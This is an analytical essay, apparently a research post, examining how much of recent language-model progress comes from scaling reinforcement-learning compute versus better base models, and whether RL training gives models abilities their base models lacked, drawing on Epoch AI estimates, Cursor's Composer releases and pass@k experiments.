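Ord was refining an earlier Epoch AI analysis of how much extra pretraining would have produced the same gain. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute, used it to estimate the compute at which an ordinary model would match o1, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA the ratio was about 9. For the two Claude models the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

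Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than their base models. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of ten is half of the hundredfold step between GPT generations.

The factor of ten includes the effect of longer answers. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off, Epoch AI estimated that training and thinking time contributed about equally, or roughly a factor of three each. But even with thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. On Ord's MATH line, 28 points for 30 times the tokens is about 19 points per tenfold increase, so doubling the length adds nearly 6 points, as much as the whole gain at equal length. Counting those points as training would raise training's share of the MATH gain from 18% to about 35%, roughly halfway to Epoch AI's even split. Different units and benchmarks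 presumably account for the rest of the gap.

The gains also depended on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five points. Scores barely changed on GeoBench, in which models guess where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Epoch AI suspected that RL helps less where answers are hard to check or depend on images, but scores on another test with images did improve. Benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with checkable answers, so the share of ordinary work that gained nothing was probably higher than a tenth.

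Epoch AI listed many reasons to distrust its factor. It changes with how long a model is allowed to think, and better pretraining methods may have distorted the fitted curve, probably making the factor too low. It also measures the gain from adding RL training for the first time, so forecasters can't use it to predict the gain from the next tenfold increase.

### The price of a fixed score

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5–10 a year. In its example from FrontierMath, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price of that score fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year, the low end of the range. If progress had continued to depend on answers 30 times as long, customers' willingness to pay would soon have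 limited it.

The price is falling because small models learn from the written reasoning of large ones, new chips do more computation per dollar, and developers train models to be concise. Epoch AI warns that small models trained on the reasoning of large ones do unusually well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere, so prices for real work may be falling more slowly.

The example also casts doubt on Ord's inference that a threefold saving in tokens signals ten times the RL compute. The saving here is 8.6-fold, close to two successive threefold savings, so his rule implies that RL compute grew about a hundredfold between o4-mini and GPT-5.2. That seems unlikely in eight months. o4-mini was also a small model, and a larger model can do more with each token.

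Developers now also control reasoning length directly. Meta trained Muse Spark to maximize correct answers, with a penalty on thinking time. On the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls thought compression. After that, its answers grew longer again as its scores rose further.

Microsoft AI published the formula for a similar penalty, which it subtracts from the reward:

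penalty = 0.25 × pass rate × (answer length ÷ maximum length)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the model already solves a problem 80% of the time. A correct answer that uses half the permitted length loses 0.10, and one that uses a tenth of it loses 0.02, so training favours the shorter answer. If the model solves the problem only 10% of the time, the same two answers lose 0.0125 and 0.0025, a difference too small to discourage long reasoning. If Meta's penalty works in a similar way, it would explain the timing of the compression. Early in a run, attempts at the same problem differ mainly in whether they are right, and length becomes the main difference only once most of them are.

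OpenAI's newer models fit this pattern too. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Greg Brockman describing GPT-5.5 as a "faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens" than GPT-5.4, so longer answers can't explain its gain. Ord's split is therefore good evidence about the first reasoning models but weak evidence about those of 2026. He said that comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be more important, but that outsiders lacked the data to do it.

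### Which base models OpenAI reused

The boldest case for crediting the gains to RL compute is Kourabi and Patel's unsourced claim that OpenAI built everything from o1 through the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o.

| Model | Kourabi and Patel | Epoch AI | The Next Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | GPT-4o | Probably GPT-4o | – |
| o3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 | – |
| GPT-5 series before GPT-5.5 | GPT-4o | – | No full retraining |
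| GPT-5.5 | – | – | Fully retrained |

Epoch AI called it "very possible" that o3 came from GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. The Next Web reported that OpenAI fully retrained no base model between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. This supports the idea that OpenAI reused an older base through GPT-5.4, though the report doesn't identify the base. The accounts can all be true if GPT-4.1 was GPT-4o with further training.

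The main problem with Kourabi and Patel's claim that the gains came from "post-training and scaling up RL compute alone" is mid-training, in which a developer resumes next-token prediction on an existing model to update its knowledge or strengthen it in a subject. They say this is how newer OpenAI models learn about more recent events. They expect OpenAI to use 5 to 10 trillion tokens for it, which is 5 to 10 times as many as Meta used for a recent model. Microsoft AI's main pretraining phase used 30 trillion tokens, so on these figures OpenAI's "same" base model could have had between a sixth and a third of a full pretraining run added to it.

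Mid-training also makes some of the gain from RL look like a gain from a better base model. Developers save the attempts a model made during one RL run and use them in mid-training for the next model, which then starts with some of the earlier run's progress.

OpenAI's record from o1 to GPT-5.4 is good evidence that a company can keep up for well over a year without a full new pretraining run, but it doesn't separate the effect of RL compute from the effects of other changes.

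### Whether pretraining had stalled

Ord started from the premise that the growth of compute for next-token prediction had "stalled out", which left only RL and longer answers still scaling. Amodei disagreed, telling Patel in February 2026 that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains". Meta reports that its rebuilt pretraining can match its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. OpenAI later retrained its base model for GPT-5.5.

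None of this quite contradicts Ord's premise, which concerned the amount of compute. Meta's figure measures efficiency, and Amodei gave no numbers. A full retraining doesn't necessarily use more compute than the last one, although The Next Web reported a higher price per token for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. The premise describes OpenAI in 2025 fairly well. It was always weaker for the industry as a whole, since even Kourabi and Patel credit gains to other companies' larger pretraining runs.

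If pretraining had stalled for good, any acceleration in 2026 would have to come from RL, longer answers or better methods. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems and would now progress even faster. It did, and by their reasoning pretraining accounts for some of the speedup. But GPT-5.5, built on the new base, scored only 2.2 points above GPT-5.4 on the ECI, within the margin of error, and the large jump came more than four months later with Astra.

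### Twenty times more RL at Cursor

The cleanest public comparison comes from Cursor, a smaller company that makes an AI code editor and trains its own coding models, called Composer. In February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) announced a model built by scaling RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model. Post-training used more compute than had gone into pretraining the base model.

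A month later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* gave scores for three generations on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.

| Model | Main change | CursorBench |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | – | 38.0 |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | 20 times more RL, same pretrained model | 44.2 |
| Composer 2 (March 2026) | New base model, more pretraining on code, new RL run | 61.3 |

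Twenty times the RL is 1.3 tenfold steps, so the gain of 6.2 points works out at

6.2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 4.8 points per tenfold step

Composer 1.5's post-training used more compute than its pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL must have used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining. Total compute therefore roughly doubled for those 6.2 points. Composer 2 then gained 17.1 points, nearly three times as many, in under six weeks. It also beat Composer 1.5 by 13.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public coding tests.

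Even this comparison includes other changes. With Composer 1.5, Cursor introduced a technique in which the model summarizes its work when it runs out of context and then continues, which should help on long tasks regardless of the amount of RL. Cursor also describes Composer 1.5 as a model that thinks before it answers. The post gives no unit for "20x", so it could refer to training steps or compute. The benchmark is Cursor's own, though its tasks are harder to pass by remembering public code and are larger, with a median of 181 changed lines against 7 to 10 in two popular public tests.

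Composer 2 shows how much the base matters. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared candidates, chose Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and continued its pretraining on a mixture made up mostly of code. To check that this was worthwhile, Cursor ran a small controlled experiment on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model:

1. It continued pretraining with a small, a medium and a large amount of compute, producing three base models.
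2. It gave each one the same brief fine-tuning on example answers.
3. It put each through an identical RL run and compared the rewards after the same number of steps.

The better a model had become at predicting Cursor's code, the higher its reward after RL. Three data points from one small model are too few to estimate reliably how much RL a given amount of pretraining can replace, but they do show that the same RL compute produces different results on different base models.

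Comparisons at other times and companies are less clear. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, kept the Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, but Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, lists larger-scale training, more advanced RL environments and new learning methods among the changes. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports continued gains from more RL steps on SWE-1.6, a rival coding model, but its developers had also added many more environments and improved the data. SWE-1.6 also learned to think harder and take more turns on difficult problems, so longer answers contributed to its gains.

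### Recipes that make compute count

A recipe is the reward, the choice of problems, the update rule and everything else about RL training except the amount. Cursor, for example, changed the step in DeepSeek's advantage formula that divides by the group's standard deviation.

If a model makes 16 correct attempts at one problem and a length penalty takes 0.01 off the reward for half of them, the mean reward is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. Eight right and eight wrong attempts would give the same advantages, so training would respond as strongly to a trivial difference in length as to the difference between right and wrong. Cursor therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Microsoft AI kept the division, but it filters out problems that the model usually solves, which removes many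 of the same cases. Neither change needs more compute.

Other recipe changes let a laboratory make good use of compute that would not have helped before. Microsoft AI found that early runs sometimes collapsed because small numerical differences between the software that wrote the attempts and the software that updated the model built up over many steps until scores suddenly fell. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse often didn't help, since the damage had begun earlier. Once the company had fixed the mismatch and added controls on how far one update could move the model, runs could last for thousands of steps. An outsider would see more RL compute and higher scores, both made possible by the better recipe.

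### Carrying RL progress to a new base

Microsoft AI's remedy for collapsed runs also lets it change base models without repeating RL training from the start, as a laboratory would normally have to do. The company keeps the answers its models write during RL, fine-tunes the new base model to reproduce a selection of them, and continues RL from there. It calls this self-distillation.

Training on about a million saved answers was enough to match the model that wrote them. Each update in its RL runs uses at most 12,000 answers, so a million would cover only about 80 of the thousands of updates. Much larger sets added little and risked leaving too little variety in the trained model's output for RL to improve it.

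Including answers from very early in the run lowered performance, which took many more RL steps to recover. Using only fresh answers from the final model also gave weaker results once RL resumed, possibly because the answers were too alike. The best mixture covered many different problems and drew on a range of strong checkpoints from late in the run. Before lengthening the answers, Microsoft AI also mixed in mid-training data, because the model could otherwise forget how to handle long texts.

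A company can pay for a long RL run once, then transfer most of the gains to each new base model for the price of a fine-tuning run. This weakens the concern that RL training is lost whenever the base model is replaced.

Training on another model's saved answers makes RL compute harder to count. If a developer reports only the RL it ran after the transfer, the total leaves out the compute that produced those answers, just as counting R1 without R1-Zero does. Base models can inherit RL in the same way. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek's V3, the usual baseline for R1, had learned from the output of an earlier version of R1. Comparing V3 with R1 therefore doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of RL, even though they are the best-documented pair.

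### What share belongs to RL compute

Reinforcement learning accounted for a large share of the gains early in its scaling. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points on the AIME in a single run from one base model, including the gain from longer answers.

Later RL scaling accounted for a smaller share of the gains. With fourfold annual growth, RL compute adds an estimated 1.7 to 4.7 ECI points a year, or 12–34% of the recent pace. Cursor's figures imply a similar share. Composer gained 23.3 points over two releases, and 6.2 of those (27%) came with the step that mainly added RL. The agreement is partly luck, since the two scales are unrelated and Composer 2 also had a substantial RL run. A reasonable guess is that RL scaling produced between a tenth and a third of the gains after RL spending caught up with pretraining. The true share could be higher if recipes have improved a lot since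 2025.

Better data would narrow the range, but it might not yield a single number. For example, a hypothetical company could choose between two base models and two amounts of RL.

| | Little RL | Much RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 40% | 46% |
| New base model | 50% | 62% |

Going from the worst combination to the best adds 22 points. RL accounts for 6 of them (27%) if the company scales RL first, and 12 (55%) if it replaces the base model first. Both figures are correct, and they differ because RL adds more points on the better base model.

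A useful answer would need results for the old and new base models, each with the old and new amounts of RL training, using the same recipe and the same limit on answer length throughout. Outsiders almost never have more than two of these four results, the old model with its old training and the new model with its new training. The RL curves that laboratories publish cover at most one of the two models. The leading laboratories could supply all four results from experiments they have probably already run.

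## Whether RL training gave models abilities their base models lacked

Even if RL scaling produced only a modest share of recent gains, it could still have given models abilities their base models lacked. The experiments behind the claim that RL elicits abilities base models already have mostly used mathematics and coding benchmarks, where the base models could already solve most problems given enough attempts. A sharper test is whether RL enables a model to solve problems it previously failed even after hundreds of attempts.

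### Longer training at Nvidia

Nvidia's ProRL was an early counterexample. The ProRL team argued that other researchers had stopped RL after a few hundred steps, before new ways of reasoning could develop (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*). Nvidia trained for much longer and periodically reset the reference model, an earlier copy of the model being trained. A penalty keeps the trained model close to this copy, and if the copy never changes, the penalty increasingly limits further learning.

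*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, on which ProRL did well and its starting model did badly. Wu and colleagues found something similar on other logic puzzles. But ProRL's starting model had already learned from R1's written reasoning. Sun and colleagues add that such results often come from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell where a new skill came from.

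### A puzzle language no model had seen

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called DELTA to avoid that problem. Part of it comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so the puzzles could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern of colours.

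Their model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion parameters. It had 742 puzzles to train on and 100 for testing, and it solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary RL failed too, since every attempt earned zero. Training in stages worked:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. Complete solutions stayed below 1% of attempts.
2. The researchers then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the success rate still stayed below 1%.
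3. The rate then shot up, and the finished model solved all the test puzzles.

They call this delayed jump "grokking", a term for a network suddenly generalizing after long training with little visible progress. The flat stretch may hide some learning. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total, so a success rate of 0.1% would produce less than one correct program per step on average. A tenfold improvement from there would still barely show on a chart.

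The starting model failed all 12,800 attempts, but it might still have been able to solve a puzzle. A model with a true success rate of one in 4,300 would fail that many times in a row about 5% of the time. The result does show that the starting model would have needed at least thousands of attempts to solve a puzzle, while the trained model needed about one.

With the same method, partial credit on a harder family of puzzles, PREPEND, rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also tried training the model on related puzzles first. Practice on matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

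In another part of DELTA, the same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After 300 steps of RL on six kinds of simulation, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two kinds, up from almost none. It solved less than 10% of the hardest versions, and almost none of the problems that needed a different idea, such as recognizing that a ball would repeat the same path forever.

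### Combining skills the model already had

The bouncing-ball result suggests that one way RL can add an ability is by teaching a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16".

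Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. It wrote worked examples while it could see the definitions, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on those examples with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each name meant. In the RL stage, the model had to predict the output of nested functions from their names alone. The researchers trained it on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

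RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If the model could chain functions without adding errors, it would solve about 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function problems. Its actual accuracy was below 25% on two-function problems and close to zero on three-function problems, so it had learned the individual functions but could not reliably chain them.

Over about 600 steps of RL on two-function string problems, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to about 15% on problems with four, though it had trained on neither. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same two-function problems improved three-function accuracy by less than one percentage point. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned Countdown's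 basic steps, but had never practised combining them, solved 35% of the harder puzzles after RL on the string problems.

These averages alone don't refute the elicitation claim, since a model with a low pass@1 can still have a high pass@k. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared pass@k as well. They report large gains on hard combinations where the starting model's pass@k was near zero. On easier problems, RL only made success more frequent.

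They use the term "reranking illusion" for the effect of mixing easy and hard problems in one benchmark. Suppose that, given many attempts, a base model solves 88 of 90 easy problems and none of 10 hard ones, and that after RL it solves 84 of the easy ones and 3 of the hard ones. The total falls from 88 to 87, which hides the three newly solved hard problems. Yue and colleagues compared lists of solved problems as well as totals and found almost no newly solved problems, but their benchmarks may have contained few problems of the right difficulty to show such gains.

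### Why other combination experiments failed

Similar experiments have had mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier mathematics benchmark by several of the DELTA researchers, RL often brought models above 69% on separate skills, but they almost always failed on problems that needed two skills at once. Yuan and colleagues point out that the training included no combined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports their point. It found that RL on combined tasks also helped with the separate skills, while training on separate skills was often not enough for the combined tasks.

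*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a further positive result on Countdown puzzles. Models trained on puzzles with three and four numbers also improved on puzzles with more numbers. With 32 attempts, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles, and models solved around 40% of six-number puzzles.

Three other studies found that RL could not get started without help:

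- In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them RL brought no improvement, although the model could do each part. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.
- Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, used short programs that transform grids of numbers, and measured success in 64 attempts. Fine-tuning on a handful of well-chosen examples taught models to combine operations. RL preserved that ability but did not extend it to longer combinations.
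- In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct RL on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy after 80 million tokens. A supervised warm-up brought the model to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%.

The experiments are easier to reconcile if RL needs occasional successes to build on. Yuan and colleagues' starting model solved about 5% of the three-function problems, so it presumably succeeded more often on the two-function problems it trained on. At a 5% success rate, 16 attempts include at least one success 56% of the time. In the four-function experiment, successes were too rare for RL to build on. This doesn't explain why RL took Ma and Anand's models no further, even though they could already combine operations.

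*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that RL enabled a model that reads images to solve some mazes it previously could not. Before RL, it scored zero on mazes with at least five steps or two turns, even with 512 attempts. Afterward, it could handle paths of about six steps, up from two, and solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes.

### How a model gains some problems and loses others

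Even if RL can add abilities, the total number of problems a model can solve often falls after training. Zhou's *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) traced the losses to problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. On a problem with a 1% success rate, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time, so updates from easier problems can erase the rare correct approach before training rewards it.

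Zhou's remedy was to have the untouched base model attempt each training problem eight times. If all eight attempts failed, training kept the model close to the base on that problem and used RL only on the others. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this beat ordinary GRPO on single attempts and on the number of problems solvable within 256 attempts. Zhou describes it as a way to prevent losses and doesn't claim that it finds new solutions.

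In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 140 steps, about 20 passes through 7,500 problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable later. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

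Some of the problems must look newly solvable only by luck, since a model with a one in 256 chance of solving a problem has a 37% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The result of the researchers' second experiment is harder to explain by luck. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

Under DeepSeek's formula, a model would learn nothing from a problem if all eight of its attempts failed. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, so training made the common wrong answers less likely and left more probability for other answers, including rare correct ones. They then developed a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes.

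Yao and colleagues proposed in 2025 that RL has two stages. Training changes a token's probability roughly in proportion to how often the model already uses it, so at first common successful approaches become more likely and rare ones barely change. Once the common approaches are close to certain, their growth slows, and occasional successes with rare approaches can start to make those approaches noticeably more likely. On this account, the range of problems the model can solve narrows at first and widens with longer training.

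Their simplified example works only if the rare approach earns a higher reward than the common one. With pass-or-fail rewards both earn the same, although the researchers argue that other terms in the update create differences. Their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B measured the variety of the model's output during training, not how many problems it could solve at each stage. Variety fell and then rose under three methods but collapsed under standard GRPO. Chen and colleagues' model got worse with longer training, so extra steps don't guarantee the second stage.

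Both teams started from the same base model and the same 7,500 training problems, and tested their methods on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Team | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | None (base model) | 6.4 | 23.6 | 46.7 |
| | GRPO | 9.2 | 26.4 | 46.7 |
| | GRPO, learning only from below-average attempts | 9.5 | 28.7 | 66.7 |
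| Chen and colleagues | None (base model) | 7.4 | 26.4 | 53.3 |
| | GRPO | 10.8 | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| | Focus on problems with few or no successes | 9.9 | 32.0 | 63.3 |

The two base-model scores at 256 attempts should match but differ by two problems, and the best methods gained only six and three problems, so the results are weak evidence for any particular method. Still, both teams got their best results by discouraging wrong answers more than rewarding right ones, which suggests that the losses Yue and colleagues found depend partly on the training method.

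Laboratories may have little reason to adopt such methods, since most users ask a model a question only once. On MATH-500, Chen and colleagues' method answered 75.6% of problems correctly in a single attempt (pass@1), against 77.5% for GRPO.

### What Meta's curves show

Muse Spark is one of the few large commercial models with a published RL curve for success within multiple attempts. Meta shows pass@1 and pass@16 both rising log-linearly with training steps, and concludes that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the variety of its reasoning.

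The curves do rule out a severe collapse, because pass@16 would have fallen to the level of pass@1 if all 16 attempts had become identical. But pass@1 and pass@16 would also both rise if the elicitation claim were true. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt has a pass@16 of 56%. Raising that chance to 20% brings pass@16 to 97%, even though the model could already solve every problem.

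Sixteen attempts may also be too few to reveal these losses, which often appear only with tens or hundreds of attempts. Training can raise pass@k at a small k and lower it at a large one. In one of Yao and colleagues' runs, pass@8 on MMLU-Pro, an academic test, rose from 67.6% to 69.7%, while pass@256 fell from 100% to 93.8%. The base model's perfect score probably includes lucky guesses, because the test is multiple choice.

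Meta measured pass@16 on its training problems, so some of the gain could come from learning those particular problems. A second chart shows accuracy also rising on problems outside the training set, which is good evidence of generalization but doesn't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. To settle that, Meta would need to publish a pass@k curve for the base model, with k in the hundreds, on problems neither model had trained on. Microsoft AI used held-out tests for its MAI-Thinking-1 curves but reported only pass@1.

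### How many attempts count as being able

All these studies limit k, the number of attempts a model gets at each problem, because with unlimited attempts any base model could eventually complete any task. The limit could be based on the cost of repeated attempts.

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. On average it needs

1,000,000 × 10,000 = 10 billion tokens

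for one solution. The table compares this with higher success rates, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

| Success rate | Tokens per solution | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | $1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 billion | $100,000 |

At the same length and price, the 1,024 attempts per problem that Yue and colleagues allowed would cost about $100, and the 8,192 that Wu and colleagues allowed would cost about $820. Someone would also have to pick out the right answer, which is practical for a million proofs or pieces of code because a program can check them, but not for a million legal briefs, which people would have to read.

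RL training faces a similar limit. DeepSeek's whole R1-Zero run consisted of about 5.3 million attempts. Using all of them on this one problem would have produced about five successes, so in practice the model would never earn a reward on a problem this hard until it had improved on others.

Defenders of the elicitation claim can reply that a base model that succeeds once in a million attempts still does far better than chance. Picking one answer out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, while specifying 10,000 tokens from nothing could take up to 160,000 bits. Even allowing for a problem's many correct solutions, the base model has clearly supplied most of what is needed. By this measure RL adds very little, but its contribution can still decide whether anyone could use the answer.

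The two sides can therefore agree on the facts and disagree about the word "ability". For forecasting, the most useful definition is that a model can do a task if it succeeds within a number of attempts that someone would pay for and could check. By that definition, RL gave the Manufactoria model an ability it had lacked. On Yue and colleagues' mathematics problems, it mostly let models succeed in fewer attempts at problems they could already solve.

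### Tasks with many steps

The definition matters even more for agents, which work through long tasks by using software. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. If the base model gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.000027

or about one in 38,000. If RL raises the success rate per step to 99%, the chance becomes

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

RL has taught the model no new kind of step here. For individual steps, it has only drawn out what the base model could already do, but a user who needs the whole task done would see a new ability. At 1,000 tokens per step, the base model would need nearly 4 billion tokens per completed task, while the trained model would need about 270,000.

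Repeated attempts are also harder with agents than with mathematics problems. An agent that has deleted a customer's files can't try again in the same environment, so each attempt needs a fresh copy. But real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so the calculation overstates how fast their chances of success fall. RL may teach agents how to recover from mistakes.

Epoch AI credits RL with making some of METR's long tasks possible, but sees little sign that scaling RL lets a model do more reasoning in a single pass, the computation that produces each token. If Epoch is right, the new abilities come largely from linking more steps together, much as in the string experiments.

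### Which version of the claim survives

The strongest of the three readings of the elicitation claim, that RL *cannot* extend a model's abilities, is wrong unless "ability" includes anything a model could do given unlimited attempts. In the Manufactoria and maze experiments, RL led to successes on problems where the models had started with none in at least 128 attempts per problem. The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, but one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible.

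The narrowest reading, that RL did not extend what models could do in the original experiments, holds up for short runs on familiar mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues' results qualify it, because a model can become able to solve some new problems even when the total number it can solve falls.

The interpretation that matters most to forecasters is that gains from RL will run out unless the base model improves. It has not been refuted, but nobody has tested it at the scale of the leading laboratories. The successful experiments all started from a model that had some of the necessary skills, or used a training signal that could lead the model to them. Where both were missing, more RL did not help. The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their training curves also support this interpretation, but their experiments used far less compute than the training of commercial models.

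This reading was right that base models would remain important to new releases. OpenAI apparently kept improving its models on an old base for well over a year, but it then trained a new one for GPT-5.5. Cursor gained far more from a release with a new base model than from scaling RL on the old one.

The timing of those gains is harder to predict, since OpenAI's large jump came only with Astra, more than four months after GPT-5.5. The delay would make sense if a new base model needs long RL training before its advantages show, but Astra was OpenAI's largest training run and may have had its own new base model.
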